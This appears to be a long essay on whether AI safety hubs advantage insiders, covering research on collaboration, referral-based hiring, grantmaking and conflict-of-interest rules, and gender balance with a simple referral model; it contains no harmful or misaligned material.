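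When two authors meet at a hub, it is hard to know whether they would have met elsewhere. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* by randomising who met. Harvard Medical School was offering $50,000 grants for medical imaging research, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. About 400 researchers came. Each evening the organisers randomly assigned them to four rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes showing each other posters of their ideas.

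Among pairs who came on the same evening, 0.16 per cent of those in different rooms later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 per cent of those who shared a room, an increase of 75 per cent. Every participant had also received a booklet with the posters and contact details of everyone from all three evenings, so people in different rooms knew about each other and what the others wanted to work on. Talking face to face evidently made people more likely to apply together than the booklet alone did.

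In absolute terms the effect was small. Boudreau and colleagues counted 19 pairs of joint applicants from the same room, compared with the 11 expected by chance. The eight extra pairs involve at most 16 people, or about one participant in 25. With so few cases the estimate is imprecise, and it is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in some versions of the analysis but not in others. The effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

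Researchers in the same clinical area benefited most from sharing a room, whereas among the start-ups, closeness mattered most for firms that were unlike each other. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. A neighbour is a good source of technical tips if they know something you do not, but a joint grant application requires an interest in the same problem. In a hub that houses both interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, and policy analysts, people might therefore co-author mostly within their own group but get most of their unexpected ideas from the other.

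Members of a hub meet for months rather than for 90 minutes, so the total effect on collaboration could be much bigger than at Harvard. But the Harvard researchers had an unusually good reason to pair up, since applications needed at least two investigators and were due within weeks. The experiment also does not show that the extra partnerships produced good research. Its result is still encouraging for outsiders, because a single well-organised evening made a measurable difference.

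### How safety organisations choose staff

Advice and co-authors help people do better work, but the charge of unfairness concerns cases where two people do equally good work and only one of them is known to the employer. In MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman reports on 23 interviews he held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked directly with a candidate, or having a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation, ahead of credentials, interviews or even publications.

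Teichman traces the preference to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations often cannot hire more people even when they have the money. They need to be sure a new hire will need little supervision. A paper shows that a project succeeded, but it may not show who had the idea or how much help each author needed. A colleague who sat next to the candidate for three months knows both. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

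BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that the managers it covered mostly struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They wanted a strong track record, but this could be "a few impressive projects" rather than years in a job. Outsiders can complete such projects, but they have difficulty getting a busy manager to look closely enough to be impressed.

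Neither organisation is neutral. MATS mentors observe trainees for months, so MATS has an interest in concluding that employers value long observation. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and the interviewees came from organisations that MATS already knew. Still, hiring managers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they rely on people they know, since most employers would find this slightly embarrassing to admit.

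Few advertised jobs are open to beginners. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* counted 69 open posts at eight safety organisations that publish their vacancies in machine-readable form. Only 6 per cent, or about four posts, were accessible to someone early in their career, and 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. The eight organisations are a small part of the field, and the count excludes the frontier AI companies. But if it is roughly representative, most junior people will have to enter through a fellowship or someone who knows them.

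Some employers let anyone apply. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited anyone to apply to Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team through public links, and wrote that there was "no one 'type'" they were looking for. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, hires in rounds with defined stages. According to GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, staff who run these rounds also build contact lists and write to the people on them. Anyone can apply to these rounds, but people on a list are more likely to know about them and may take the message as a sign that they have a chance.

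Headhunting is another way to reach employers. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organisation, keeps a database of more than 16,000 candidates. An AI system searches it for people who match a hiring manager's description, and a human headhunter refines the list. In one recent quarter the service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. This could bring unknown candidates to an employer's attention without their having to meet anyone socially first. The results so far are modest, with just over 40 people placed since 2025, and 80,000 Hours wants its new headhunters to have professional networks of their own.

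Access to a hub probably makes little difference for one sizeable group of jobs. Frontier AI companies employ engineers to build safety measures into their products, and Teichman found that they fill these posts largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems.

Sharing a workplace may also help people after they are hired. *The Old Boys' Club* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2023) studied a large financial institution that regularly moved managers between teams, so employees gained or lost contact with a particular manager for reasons unrelated to their own work. Employees who had more face-to-face interaction with their managers were promoted at a higher rate, which could account for a third of the gender gap in promotions there. These managers already supervised the people they promoted, whereas most people at a hub work for somebody else. But junior researchers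 at a hub regularly meet people who will later make hiring decisions, and it would be surprising if that had no effect.

### What a recommendation is worth

Employers accused of favouring people they know can reasonably reply that recommendations contain real information. If a trusted researcher has watched somebody work for three months, ignoring the researcher's opinion for the sake of fairness would mean hiring worse people for work that may be important. This defence depends on how much employers learn from a recommendation that they would not learn from an application.

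Pallais and Sands (2015), in *Why the Referential Treatment*, measured this on oDesk, a freelancing website now called Upwork. Ordinary company records are misleading here because they cover only the people a company hired. If managers already take recommendations into account, they will hire an unrecommended candidate only when the rest of the application is excellent, and the two groups may then perform equally well. Pallais and Sands avoided this problem by doing the hiring themselves. They hired workers in the Philippines, asked them to recommend others, invited those people and a random sample of unrecommended freelancers to apply, and hired everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less.

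Four months later, the researchers offered the same people a new job through a firm with a different name. The recommenders had no connection to the firm or the job, so nobody could be working hard to please a friend. J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market* reports that 173 recommended workers and 92 others accepted. The job was to answer questions about three musicians' Twitter accounts every day for five days. Recommended workers submitted answers on 76 per cent of days, 11 percentage points more than the others. When the job ended, 82 per cent of recommended workers applied to continue, 20 points more than the others.

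These gaps did not shrink after controlling for everything on the workers' résumés, so the recommenders knew something about their acquaintances that an employer could not have learned from an application. J-PAL reports that recommendations were most informative when they came from good workers who knew the candidate well. Teichman's interviewees trusted assessments from known safety researchers for much the same reason.

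Although recommendations were informative on average, they were a poor guide to individual workers. Whether a worker had one explained only just over 1 per cent of the variation in who handed in their work, and about 5 per cent of the variation in who wanted to continue. Workers without one still delivered on about 65 per cent of days. Using recommendations as one piece of evidence among several would have helped an employer choose slightly better, but requiring one would have excluded many reliable people.

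Pallais and Sands tested the diligence of oDesk workers who answered questions about Twitter for $3 an hour, whereas AI safety research employers want judgement about which problems are worth working on. A mentor who has seen a candidate exercise that judgement could know far more than an oDesk worker knows about a friend, so a recommendation in AI safety may be considerably more valuable than one on oDesk. It may also be less valuable if the recommender has only had a few lunches with the candidate. The evidence supports relying on people who have seen the candidate's work, which is narrower than relying on anyone in the network.

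In another of their experiments, Pallais and Sands had people write slogans in pairs. Recommended workers did substantially better when paired with the person who had recommended them than with a stranger. A small team at a hub might therefore work better if it hires a friend of a current member, even if the friend is no more talented than the other applicants. This is a legitimate reason for the team to prefer the friend, though it disadvantages applicants who don't know anyone there.

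People often lack a recommendation only because nobody well known in the field has seen them work, so the lack of one is not a sign of low ability. If hubs and fellowships are where well-known people see others work, admission to them affects later hiring, even when each employer acts reasonably.

### Jobs that depend on context

The insiders' advantage is probably greatest for generalists such as programme managers and recruiters. Kairos and Constellation report that many employers get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post. A non-research post often attracts hundreds of applications, of which zero to five meet the basic requirements of commitment to the mission, general competence and "meaningful AI safety context". These numbers are rough, based on the two groups' own experience and anecdotes from organisations they know.

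They do not think every such job needs an insider. Finance, legal and personnel work needs professional skill, and employers can usually hire for it from outside the field. They do think a programme manager needs a detailed picture of the field, because the manager decides which projects to back and would otherwise miss good opportunities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes a similar case for fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting and training people for the field. The reviewer says even a junior fieldbuilder needs, among other things, a deep understanding of the risks and a broad network of contacts, and doubts that anybody can acquire the necessary knowledge in a reading group.

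Research fellowships are an established way for researchers to pick up this context. Kairos and Constellation expect about 20 of them to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 people in about seven programmes for everyone else. With so few programmes, generalists get matched to jobs through "ad hoc referrals and personal networks", and Kairos and Constellation believe the field regularly misses promising candidates as a result. The fieldbuilder who wrote the review came to the same conclusion about personal connections after entering the field through Astra, which provided a mentor, contacts and six months in the Bay Area, and could not imagine making the move from outside without something similar.

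Kairos and Constellation were announcing a residency meant to solve the problem, and the reviewer had benefited from a similar programme, so all of them had reasons to favour the conclusion. The argument is still plausible, and it makes the dispute about fairness harder to settle. If a job really requires knowing who is working on what and whom to trust, someone who has spent six months at a hub is the better candidate, and the employer who picks them has done nothing wrong. Any unfairness arose earlier, when someone decided who could spend that time there.

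Employers could be overestimating how much context new hires need. They can easily mistake familiar vocabulary and mutual acquaintances for context, and a manager with no time to train anyone has little chance to find out whether a capable outsider would have caught up in two months. A trial would help answer that question. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which by their estimate would let organisations screen four to five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do, but without the research that fellows produce.

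Outsiders often hear that they should write in public to get noticed, which would be an easy substitute for being seen at work. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) is sceptical of this advice, and Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists at the time, replied that he was too. Writing in public may also be getting less effective. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes employers sorting through a growing pile of applications, some prepared with AI. When anyone can produce a polished essay in minutes, a good essay reveals less about its author, and managers have more reason to ask somebody who has worked with the applicant.

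## Whether being near funders brings grants

Grantmakers, like employers, have to choose among many people they have never worked with. Some have shared an office with the people they might fund. Staff of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund worked from Constellation in July 2022, and some Open Philanthropy staff were still there in June 2023. It is unclear whether anyone from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, works there today.

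Smaller grantmakers have had ties to hubs too. In 2021 Oliver Habryka was running the Lightcone Offices and was also one of the recommenders who divided $9.6 million in a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round. The fund's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. In 2025 the funding platform Manifund gave budgets of at least $100,000 to ten "regrantors", AI safety experts who can each approve small grants alone (Manifund 2025). One of them, Lauren Mangla, worked at Constellation at the time, and another, Marius Hobbhahn, worked at Apollo Research, a resident of LISA.

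Some organisations moved to be closer to their funders long before there were hubs. A reader of the Berkeley guide by ES and Vaidehi pointed out that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, both started elsewhere and moved to the Bay Area for this reason. Whether such a move is worthwhile for a researcher today depends on how funders make their decisions.

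### How funders decide on a grant

A typical grant starts with an application or an invitation. A grantmaker then looks into the work, perhaps asks other people about the applicant, and recommends a decision. Knowing the right person could help at each step, but probably helps most at the first.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff identify most grantees themselves and only occasionally issue open calls for proposals. An investigator picks out a person or organisation, has a first conversation and, if still interested, writes a short note for senior colleagues. This favours people the investigator already knows or hears about when asking around. Anyone else has to publish something that gets noticed or wait for an open call.

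The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. By the end, the investigator has much more evidence than a first impression, so already knowing the applicant should matter less. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention references in its description of this stage, but if investigators do ask for outside opinions, an applicant whose colleagues they already trust will be easier to check.

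The investigator then recommends the grant to a manager and senior leadership, who typically decide within a week or two without hearing from the applicant again. The applicant therefore depends on how well, and how keenly, one person makes the case. After these approvals, mostly legal checks and paperwork remain, and over 99.5 per cent of such grants go through. Certain senior staff also have small pools of money for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval process, so one person's opinion of the applicant matters most for those grants.

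Open calls let strangers bypass the first step. Coefficient Giving's call for technical AI safety research, which had a budget of roughly $40 million, encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. The funder also takes applications on a rolling basis, from individuals as well as organisations, for training, events and other work that builds up the field. But its call for AI governance proposals closed in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explained that it was moving staff time towards proactively finding and filling important gaps. More such calls are likely, though it had not decided when. The change may well be a better use of staff time, but for now it makes being known to the staff more valuable in AI governance.

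Unsolicited grant proposals seem to have poor odds. Coefficient Giving put its historical success rate for them at about 1 to 2 per cent, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a directory of grants. The figure appears to come from Coefficient Giving's science programme and may not hold for AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, has a public application form open to anyone with a charity, a company or a fiscal sponsor (an organisation that can receive the money on their behalf). To be sure of consideration in the main round, an application must first win a smaller "Speculation Grant" from one of the fund's Speculators, who are trusted individuals chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. That figure leaves out most of the applications that failed to get a Speculation Grant, because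 they were never evaluated, so it isn't a success rate. The form requests the grant automatically, so applicants don't need to know a Speculator. Knowing one might still help, and some Speculators stay anonymous, which makes them hard for outsiders to approach.

Recommenders then decide how much each remaining organisation should get. In the 2021 round, each recommender estimated how useful various sums would be to each applicant, and software let them take turns assigning $1,000 to whatever they valued most. An organisation needed only one recommender who was keen enough, not majority support. This helps unusual projects, because sceptics can't easily block them. It also helps anyone who has a friend among the recommenders, unless the friend has to step aside. The fund changes its recommenders each round and often changes the procedure, so that advantage may not last into the next year.

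Manifund openly asks its regrantors to use their networks, and suggests asking friends or colleagues for leads. It describes a good grant as "local", meaning that it comes from the regrantor's own network and that bigger funders don't already know about it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that any grantmaker's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so giving money to many people with different contacts will find projects a central funder would miss. This is a reasonable argument as long as the networks differ, but if most regrantors know the same few hundred people in Berkeley and London, adding another regrantor won't reach many new applicants.

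Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, and includes the regrantors' reasons. Neel Nanda invited Forethought, a research group, to apply and gave it $200,000. Thomas Larsen backed a research project after hearing praise from several trusted people. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research and reported relying very heavily on colleagues' opinions. Lyptus is in Sydney, so a personal network can reach far beyond Berkeley. The list also includes many small grants, such as $900 to help a student present at a conference, and some of these may have gone to strangers.

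A first grant can also lead to others. Manifund, which is open to anyone, describes in *Why self fund your regranting* how Evan Hubinger's support for Timaeus, then a new research group, persuaded two more regrantors to add money. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and according to Manifund received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund picked this case because it turned out so well, and Timaeus might have found its first $143,000 elsewhere. Still, if one early endorsement can bring in more funders, a small advantage at the start could become a large one.

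### Who received community-building money before 2020

In late 2019, an anonymous critic made the most detailed attempt to measure favouritism in this area, using the published grants of three effective altruism programmes that funded community building: Community Building Grants, EA Grants and the EA Meta Fund. Just over half the money had gone to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85 per cent to European efforts. The critic thought the most likely reason was that the grantmakers' contacts overlapped too much. The critic added that readers could assume the piece came from an unsuccessful applicant to at least one of these programmes.

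The shares depend partly on how the critic sorted people. The critic put anyone with strong past or present ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London in that group, so a grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard counted as Oxford money. The Bay Area category included only people with no ties to Europe, so a researcher who had studied in Oxford and worked in Berkeley for years would have counted as part of the Oxford network. This makes some sense for a study of networks, but it raises the British share and lowers the Californian share.

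Groups in Europe received 89.5 per cent of the staff positions funded by Community Building Grants, while in the first public round of EA Grants, 56 per cent of the money for community projects went to rationality projects in the Bay Area and another 27 per cent to philosophy projects connected with Oxford. EA Grants then held a referral-only round, which nobody outside the organisers' network could apply to. That round gave out about $850,000, some 80 per cent more than the public round.

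The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran Community Building Grants and EA Grants, agreed that the closed rounds had relied too much on the grantmakers' network. It also published acceptance rates for Community Building Grants, which complicated the critic's explanation. The programme had accepted 80 per cent of applications from Britain, 80 per cent from the United States outside the Bay Area, 65 to 70 per cent from the rest of the world, 60 per cent from the rest of Europe and 50 per cent from the Bay Area. Europe had received most of the money mainly because more Europeans applied and they asked for larger sums, often to pay several people at a national group.

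Favouritism in judging applications therefore can't explain much of the gap in that programme. Networks may still have affected who applied. The organisers had announced the first round in only two places online, and the critic quoted someone in the Bay Area who had asked roughly three people there, none of whom knew the programme existed. The programme's leader admitted not knowing why applications were so unevenly spread.

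According to the same reply, the programme's leader had previously spoken to about half the applicants for ten minutes or more. Of these, 70 per cent were successful, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The difference is large, but the conversations may not have caused it. Some people may have learned from talking to the leader that they weren't a good fit, and decided not to apply. The most active organisers would also have been more likely to have met the leader.

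Other readers objected to the comparison with where effective altruists live. Europe had about half of the movement's local groups but a larger share of their members, around 62 per cent by one measure and 72 per cent by another, so a proportionate split would have favoured Europe anyway. Talented people also move to where the organisations are, which would concentrate grants there even if funders were fair. A manager of the Meta Fund checked its early-stage grants from the previous year and found that most had gone to people the managers had first met through the funding process.

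The person who ran the referral round had been living in Fort Worth, Texas, far from any of these centres. Working near a grantmaker is one way to get to know them, but this one had clearly kept up a network from a distance. Researchers who study where grantees live may therefore miss some of the effect of personal ties, and they can mistake the ordinary effects of geography for favouritism.

The analysis is useful evidence that closed rounds and poor publicity can favour people who are already connected. But it covers small programmes for local groups, websites and research, mostly outside AI safety, and doesn't record whether anyone had a desk at a shared office, so it can't show how much access to Constellation helps someone get a grant.

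### The inner-ring argument and the grantmakers' reply

In *EA capital allocation is an inner ring*, another critic applied C. S. Lewis's idea of an unofficial group of insiders to how effective altruists give out money. Most of the post is quotations from Lewis, and the critic left the details of how this works "as an exercise to the reader". Several readers were annoyed at having to supply the argument themselves. One welcomed the subject, saying that effective altruists tended to deny having the selfish incentives everyone else has, but wanted some evidence and a proposal. In November 2022 the critic added that the basic point still seemed right, though some of the presentation had been a mistake.

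The missing argument might go like this. A few people control most of the money and don't have time to study every applicant, so they rely on what people they trust tell them. Applicants learn this and try to become known to the right people. Nobody publishes a list of them, so newcomers have to work out who they are by watching. Anyone who depends on these people's goodwill then has a reason not to criticise them, their friends or the projects they like.

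An account by a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round supports much of this. It gave ten pieces of advice for getting funded, which the recommender considered effective but did not endorse. One was to associate with insiders without becoming close enough to create a conflict of interest. According to the recommender, insiders knew about the fund and what it wanted. Recommenders were short of time, so it went "a long way" if they knew an applicant personally or trusted somebody who did, and they were comfortable with familiar people. The recommender praised the other panel members for taking the job seriously, but thought that some applicants had received six- or seven-figure sums on remarkably little evidence.

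At that time, though, funders had more money than good places to put it. Nearly any applicant who seemed competent and harmless could get some funding, so giving a grant to an insider did not usually mean turning down an outsider. This has changed. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the same recommender, Zvi (2025), found plenty of worthy applicants in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing what the fund could support. The fund recommended grants to 89 organisations that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). When money is this tight, preferring familiar people leaves other applicants without grants.

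Grantmakers reply that they need private information about people and can't get it from a form. Someone who has just started a local group has no results to show, and the group's size is a poor guide because a few dedicated members may achieve more than a large crowd. A bad organiser can also harm the reputation of everyone involved. In the debate over the 2019 figures, one defender argued that a recommendation from a trusted acquaintance was among the quickest ways to learn whether someone was likely to cause accidental harm.

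This is a good reason to ask around about someone who will run a group or advise young people. It is a weaker reason for research, where there is often written work to read. The 2019 critic made a similar point when replying to the defender, noting that only 7 per cent of the community money from EA Grants had gone to running groups and that most had paid for philosophy or rationality projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, has been unusually open about using recommendations. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), it gave recommendations from several people it trusted as one reason for a grant. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, reports that the fund made 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023, or about 30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in 2020. These totals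 don't separate strangers from people the fund's managers already knew, so they don't show how likely a stranger was to be funded.

### Rules for grantmakers who know the applicants

*COI policies for grantmakers* (July 2023) argues that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, which deal with cases such as hiring a brother's company, are not enough for a grantmaker whose whole social circle sees them as a source of money. It calls for rules for volunteers and regrantors too, and suggests that rules could also be useful for people who are regularly asked for opinions about applicants. Someone at a hub who is often asked about their neighbours may influence many grants even if they are not a grantmaker.

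Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list relationships that could affect their grants, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can require them to tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case. The policy doesn't name casual acquaintances, so a person who sits two desks away and sometimes shares a lunch table would probably not count. However, investigators must also report any other interest that could cause a conflict, and are told to disclose when in doubt. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to the communities it funds, and considers these ties both useful and risky.

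*Request for Feedback*, a draft policy that a member of the Long-Term Future Fund published in 2020, required fund members to withdraw from decisions about close relatives and anyone they were dating or had dated within the past year. Members could take part in decisions about housemates, but had to make the relationship public if the grant went ahead. They also had to disclose close friendships, which the draft illustrated with about four hours a month of conversation, one-on-one or in a small group. A weekly lunch would come to roughly that. Ordinary friendships required no disclosure.

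Some readers found this much too lax and wanted members to withdraw when they were close friends with an applicant. They suggested that other members could research the application and the one who withdrew could still answer questions. The drafter replied that this wouldn't work for a small, part-time team. Usually only one or two members understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole fund could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. If the informed member withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take that member's word for it, in which case withdrawing would achieve very little.

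Being close to a funder can also hurt an applicant if the funder takes its conflict-of-interest rules seriously. In 2021 the recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, and believed this had cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, later circulated a stricter test version of its rules. Members would normally withdraw from discussing and voting on applicants they were close to. If nobody else could judge an application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. It would accept a judgement from someone with a conflict only if passing the application on was difficult.

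Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons, which lets donors see some conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 and disclosed that their employer had been working with it on new projects. Thomas Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to a $10,000 donation to Lightcone. Giving despite such a connection is fairly safe when the recipient is as well known as Lightcone, because many other people can judge whether it deserves the money, but it is riskier when the regrantor is the only person who has heard of the project.

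### What peer review in science suggests

Science funders have had the same argument about whether reviewers favor applicants they know, and there is much better data on that question. In *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold studied 114 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Reviewers scored each applicant's competence from 0 to 4. After accounting for sex and publications, applicants with a tie to someone on the committee scored about 0.2 points higher than those without one, which was roughly as large as men's advantage over women.

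The council did not let reviewers score applicants they were connected to, so the extra points came from the other committee members, who apparently gave higher marks to their colleagues' associates. The study was small and covered a single year, but it suggests that having the connected reviewer withdraw may not be enough to prevent favouritism when the rest of the panel know about the connection. This could easily happen at a small AI safety fund, where the managers tend to be friends with one another and with the applicants.

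Danielle Li's 2017 paper *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* covers almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Permanent and temporary members of a review committee both knew the field, but permanent members had more influence, so Li could compare applicants of similar quality who happened to be related to one kind or the other. Applicants related to a larger number of permanent members were more likely to get funded, which is evidence of bias.

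Related reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones, judging by the research that followed. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial reviewers who knew less could have made funding decisions worse. The result supports the Long-Term Future Fund's reluctance to exclude the only member who understands a project.

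Li's reviewers, however, were connected to applicants through their work. A reviewer who has cited an applicant's papers has presumably read some of them, but someone who knows the applicant socially from a hub may know little about their research. Friendship at a hub could produce a similar bias with less useful knowledge to offset it. Friends who have spent months criticising each other's drafts, though, might know each other's work better. A funder could get much of the benefit of this knowledge and limit the bias by having the person who knows the applicant explain the case and a competent reviewer from outside their circle score it.

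### Why the effect of a desk is still unknown

No study isolates the effect of hub access on AI safety grants. Simply comparing funded researchers inside and outside the hubs would be misleading, because grants have also helped people get in. Lightcone and Constellation have both counted existing funding in a candidate's favour. Hub members could therefore hold more grants than outsiders even if being near funders had no effect.

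Funders could find out more from their own applications. They could record whether the investigator had already met each applicant, and where. They could also remove the names from the proposals and have them scored by qualified reviewers who don't know the applicants. If people with hub access were funded more often than others with the same scores, the investigator might be favoring acquaintances, or might know something relevant that the proposal left out. Following the funded projects for a few years would help show which. The comparison would still leave out people who never applied because they hadn't heard that a round was open.

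## Who is left out

Critics say that hubs and the programmes around them filter out women, people without elite or technical credentials, mid-career professionals from other fields, people with unusual politics or research views, and socially awkward people. The evidence is uneven. No hub seems to have published figures on who applies and who gets in, so most of the data comes from surveys, training programmes and staff pages, which are better evidence of who is in the wider field than of how hubs choose people from it.

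### Women among researchers and applicants

Men far outnumber women in AI safety research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports roughly nine men for every woman among about 125 alignment researchers. The field has recruited heavily from effective altruism, which has two to two and a half men per woman, so that movement's imbalance explains only part of the gap.

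The best evidence on selection comes from MATS, whose trainees have worked from several hubs. In its winter 2023–24 programme, women made up about 18 per cent of applicants and 20 per cent of trainees. This supports the organisers' reply that much of the gap exists because few women apply, but it is only one cohort and doesn't rule out bias. MATS admitted women at a slightly higher rate than men, but if women apply only when they are unusually well qualified, a fair process would admit them at a clearly higher rate.

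The gender balance of applicants can also change quickly. For summer 2024, MATS had 2.6 male applicants for every female applicant, close to the ratio in effective altruism. The balance varies by subject too. Among 719 applicants to two MATS programmes who gave their gender, interest in interpretability had the highest share of men and interest in AI governance the highest share of women. A hub of interpretability researchers would probably have fewer women than a hub of policy analysts, even if both treated all applicants the same.

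The shortage of women is unlikely to be due to a lack of concern about AI. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the online AI publication Transformer, cites a 2025 poll in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. The article suggests that women may stay away partly because the field gives low priority to job losses and other near-term harms. That is a guess, and an at least equally plausible cause is that physics and software engineering take in mostly men.

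### One applicant's account

In *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous 2026 essay, a product designer describes trying to enter the part of AI safety that overlaps with animal welfare. A hackathon led to a fellowship, where the designer built a product and received invitations to speak about it. Rejections followed. One organisation turned the designer down three times in nine months, but described the product in its fundraising material and linked to the designer's website. Its leader later asked the designer to volunteer as a graphic designer for a project the organisation supported.

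Another organisation rejected the designer from a technical course and recommended its course for people without a technical background, then rejected them from that two days later. A third programme reversed its decision without explanation after the designer asked for feedback. People with comparable skills who had entered at the same time were already being asked to teach and mentor. The designer believes that programmes judge men on their potential but make women prove themselves repeatedly.

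This is one person's account of programmes and hiring, and it doesn't cover how a hub decides who gets a desk. The designer could not see the other applications, and the organisations have not given their side. The product's use in fundraising is strong evidence that one organisation thought the work was good, though a programme might have wanted different skills. The sudden reversal is harder to reconcile with careful selection, but it could have resulted from a clerical mistake or from somebody else withdrawing.

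After an automated rejection from another safety organisation, the designer counted two women among the 31 technical staff on its team page, not counting the chief executive and chief operating officer. The organisation that had used the product listed two women among 12 fellows.

How surprising these numbers are depends on the share of women in the applicant pool. If women were 28 per cent of suitable applicants, as in MATS's summer 2024 round, a group of 12 chosen without regard to gender would include two women or fewer about three times in ten, so the fellowship figure is weak evidence of anything. A team of 31 would have so few women only about once in 300 times. If women were 10 per cent of the pool, as in the survey of alignment researchers, a team of 31 would have so few nearly four times in ten. The organisation probably hired its staff over several years, when fewer women were applying,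 and the designer looked at this team page because of a rejection rather than at random. The count is a good reason to ask the organisation about its applicants, but it isn't enough to tell biased hiring from a mostly male pool.

### What recommendations do to a mostly male group

The designer also guesses that if a movement is already about 70 per cent male, and three in four people refer candidates of their own gender, selecting people by referral will create a closed loop of mostly men vouching for one another.

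The essay does not name a source for its three-in-four figure, but the figure matches a study by Hederos, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), *Gender homophily in job referrals*. Homophily is the tendency to know and recommend people like oneself. In 2015 the researchers asked 454 students at a Swedish business school to recommend another student for a real part-time job at a media company. Students would receive 5,000 kronor (roughly $600) if their candidate got the job, so they had a reason to choose someone good. Almost three in four recommended someone of their own gender, as Hederos and Sandberg (2022) reported when they registered the study.

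The school had roughly equal numbers of men and women. Participants listed five friends from the school, and according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Gender Homophily in Job Referrals* (2021), the make-up of these friendship networks accounted for about half of the tendency to refer people of the same gender. The tendency was just as strong whether the job advertisement sounded stereotypically male or female.

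Now let *m* be the male share of a group. Let *a* be the share of men's recommendations that go to men, and *b* the share of women's that go to women. If everyone recommends one person, and those people form the next group, its male share is

*m′* = *a*·*m* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)

The first term covers men recommended by men, and the second covers men recommended by women. With *m* = 0.71, the figure the designer gives for effective altruism, and *a* = *b* = 0.75, the result is 0.605, so the group becomes less male. Out of 100 people, the 71 men recommend about 18 women, while the 29 women recommend only about seven men. Another round brings the male share to 55 per cent, and further rounds move it closer to 50.

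A preference for one's own gender is not enough to keep a group mostly male. The male share rises only if women recommend more men than men recommend women, or (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*) > (1 − *a*)*m*, where *m* is the male share of the group, *a* is the share of men's recommendations that go to men, and *b* is the share of women's that go to women. In a group that is 71 per cent male, women would have to recommend men at more than about 2.4 times the rate at which men recommend women. This happens when *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.5, and the next group is about 75 per cent male.

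Rubineau and Fernandez (2015) worked out the general case in *Tipping points*. In this notation, the male share eventually settles at (1 − *b*)/(2 − *a* − *b*), whatever it was at the start, unless both genders recommend only their own. This holds even if some people recommend no one or members leave at different times, though both affect how quickly the share settles.

### When recommendations make the imbalance worse

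Rubineau and Fernandez also found that recommendations can deepen an imbalance when something else already favours one gender. The most relevant case for AI safety is a mostly male pool of interested people. In the Swedish students' gender-balanced school, a typical man recommended three men for every woman. If 2.6 men are interested in AI safety for every woman, the same man would have 7.8 suitable male contacts for each suitable female contact, and about 89 per cent of his recommendations would go to men. A woman would have three suitable female contacts for every 2.6 suitable male contacts, so only 54 per cent of her recommendations would go to women.

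These rates are close to the 85 and 50 per cent in the earlier example. At these rates, a group that is 71 per cent male would become 76 per cent male after one round and eventually about 80 per cent male. Open applications from the same pool would produce a group that is 72 per cent male. In this example, the shortage of women in the pool causes most of the imbalance, and recommendations add to it.

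| Assumption, starting from 71 per cent men | Male share after one round | Eventual male share |
|---|---|---|
| Both genders choose their own 75 per cent of the time | 60.5% | 50% |
| The same, but each man recommends twice as many people as each woman | 67% | 64% |
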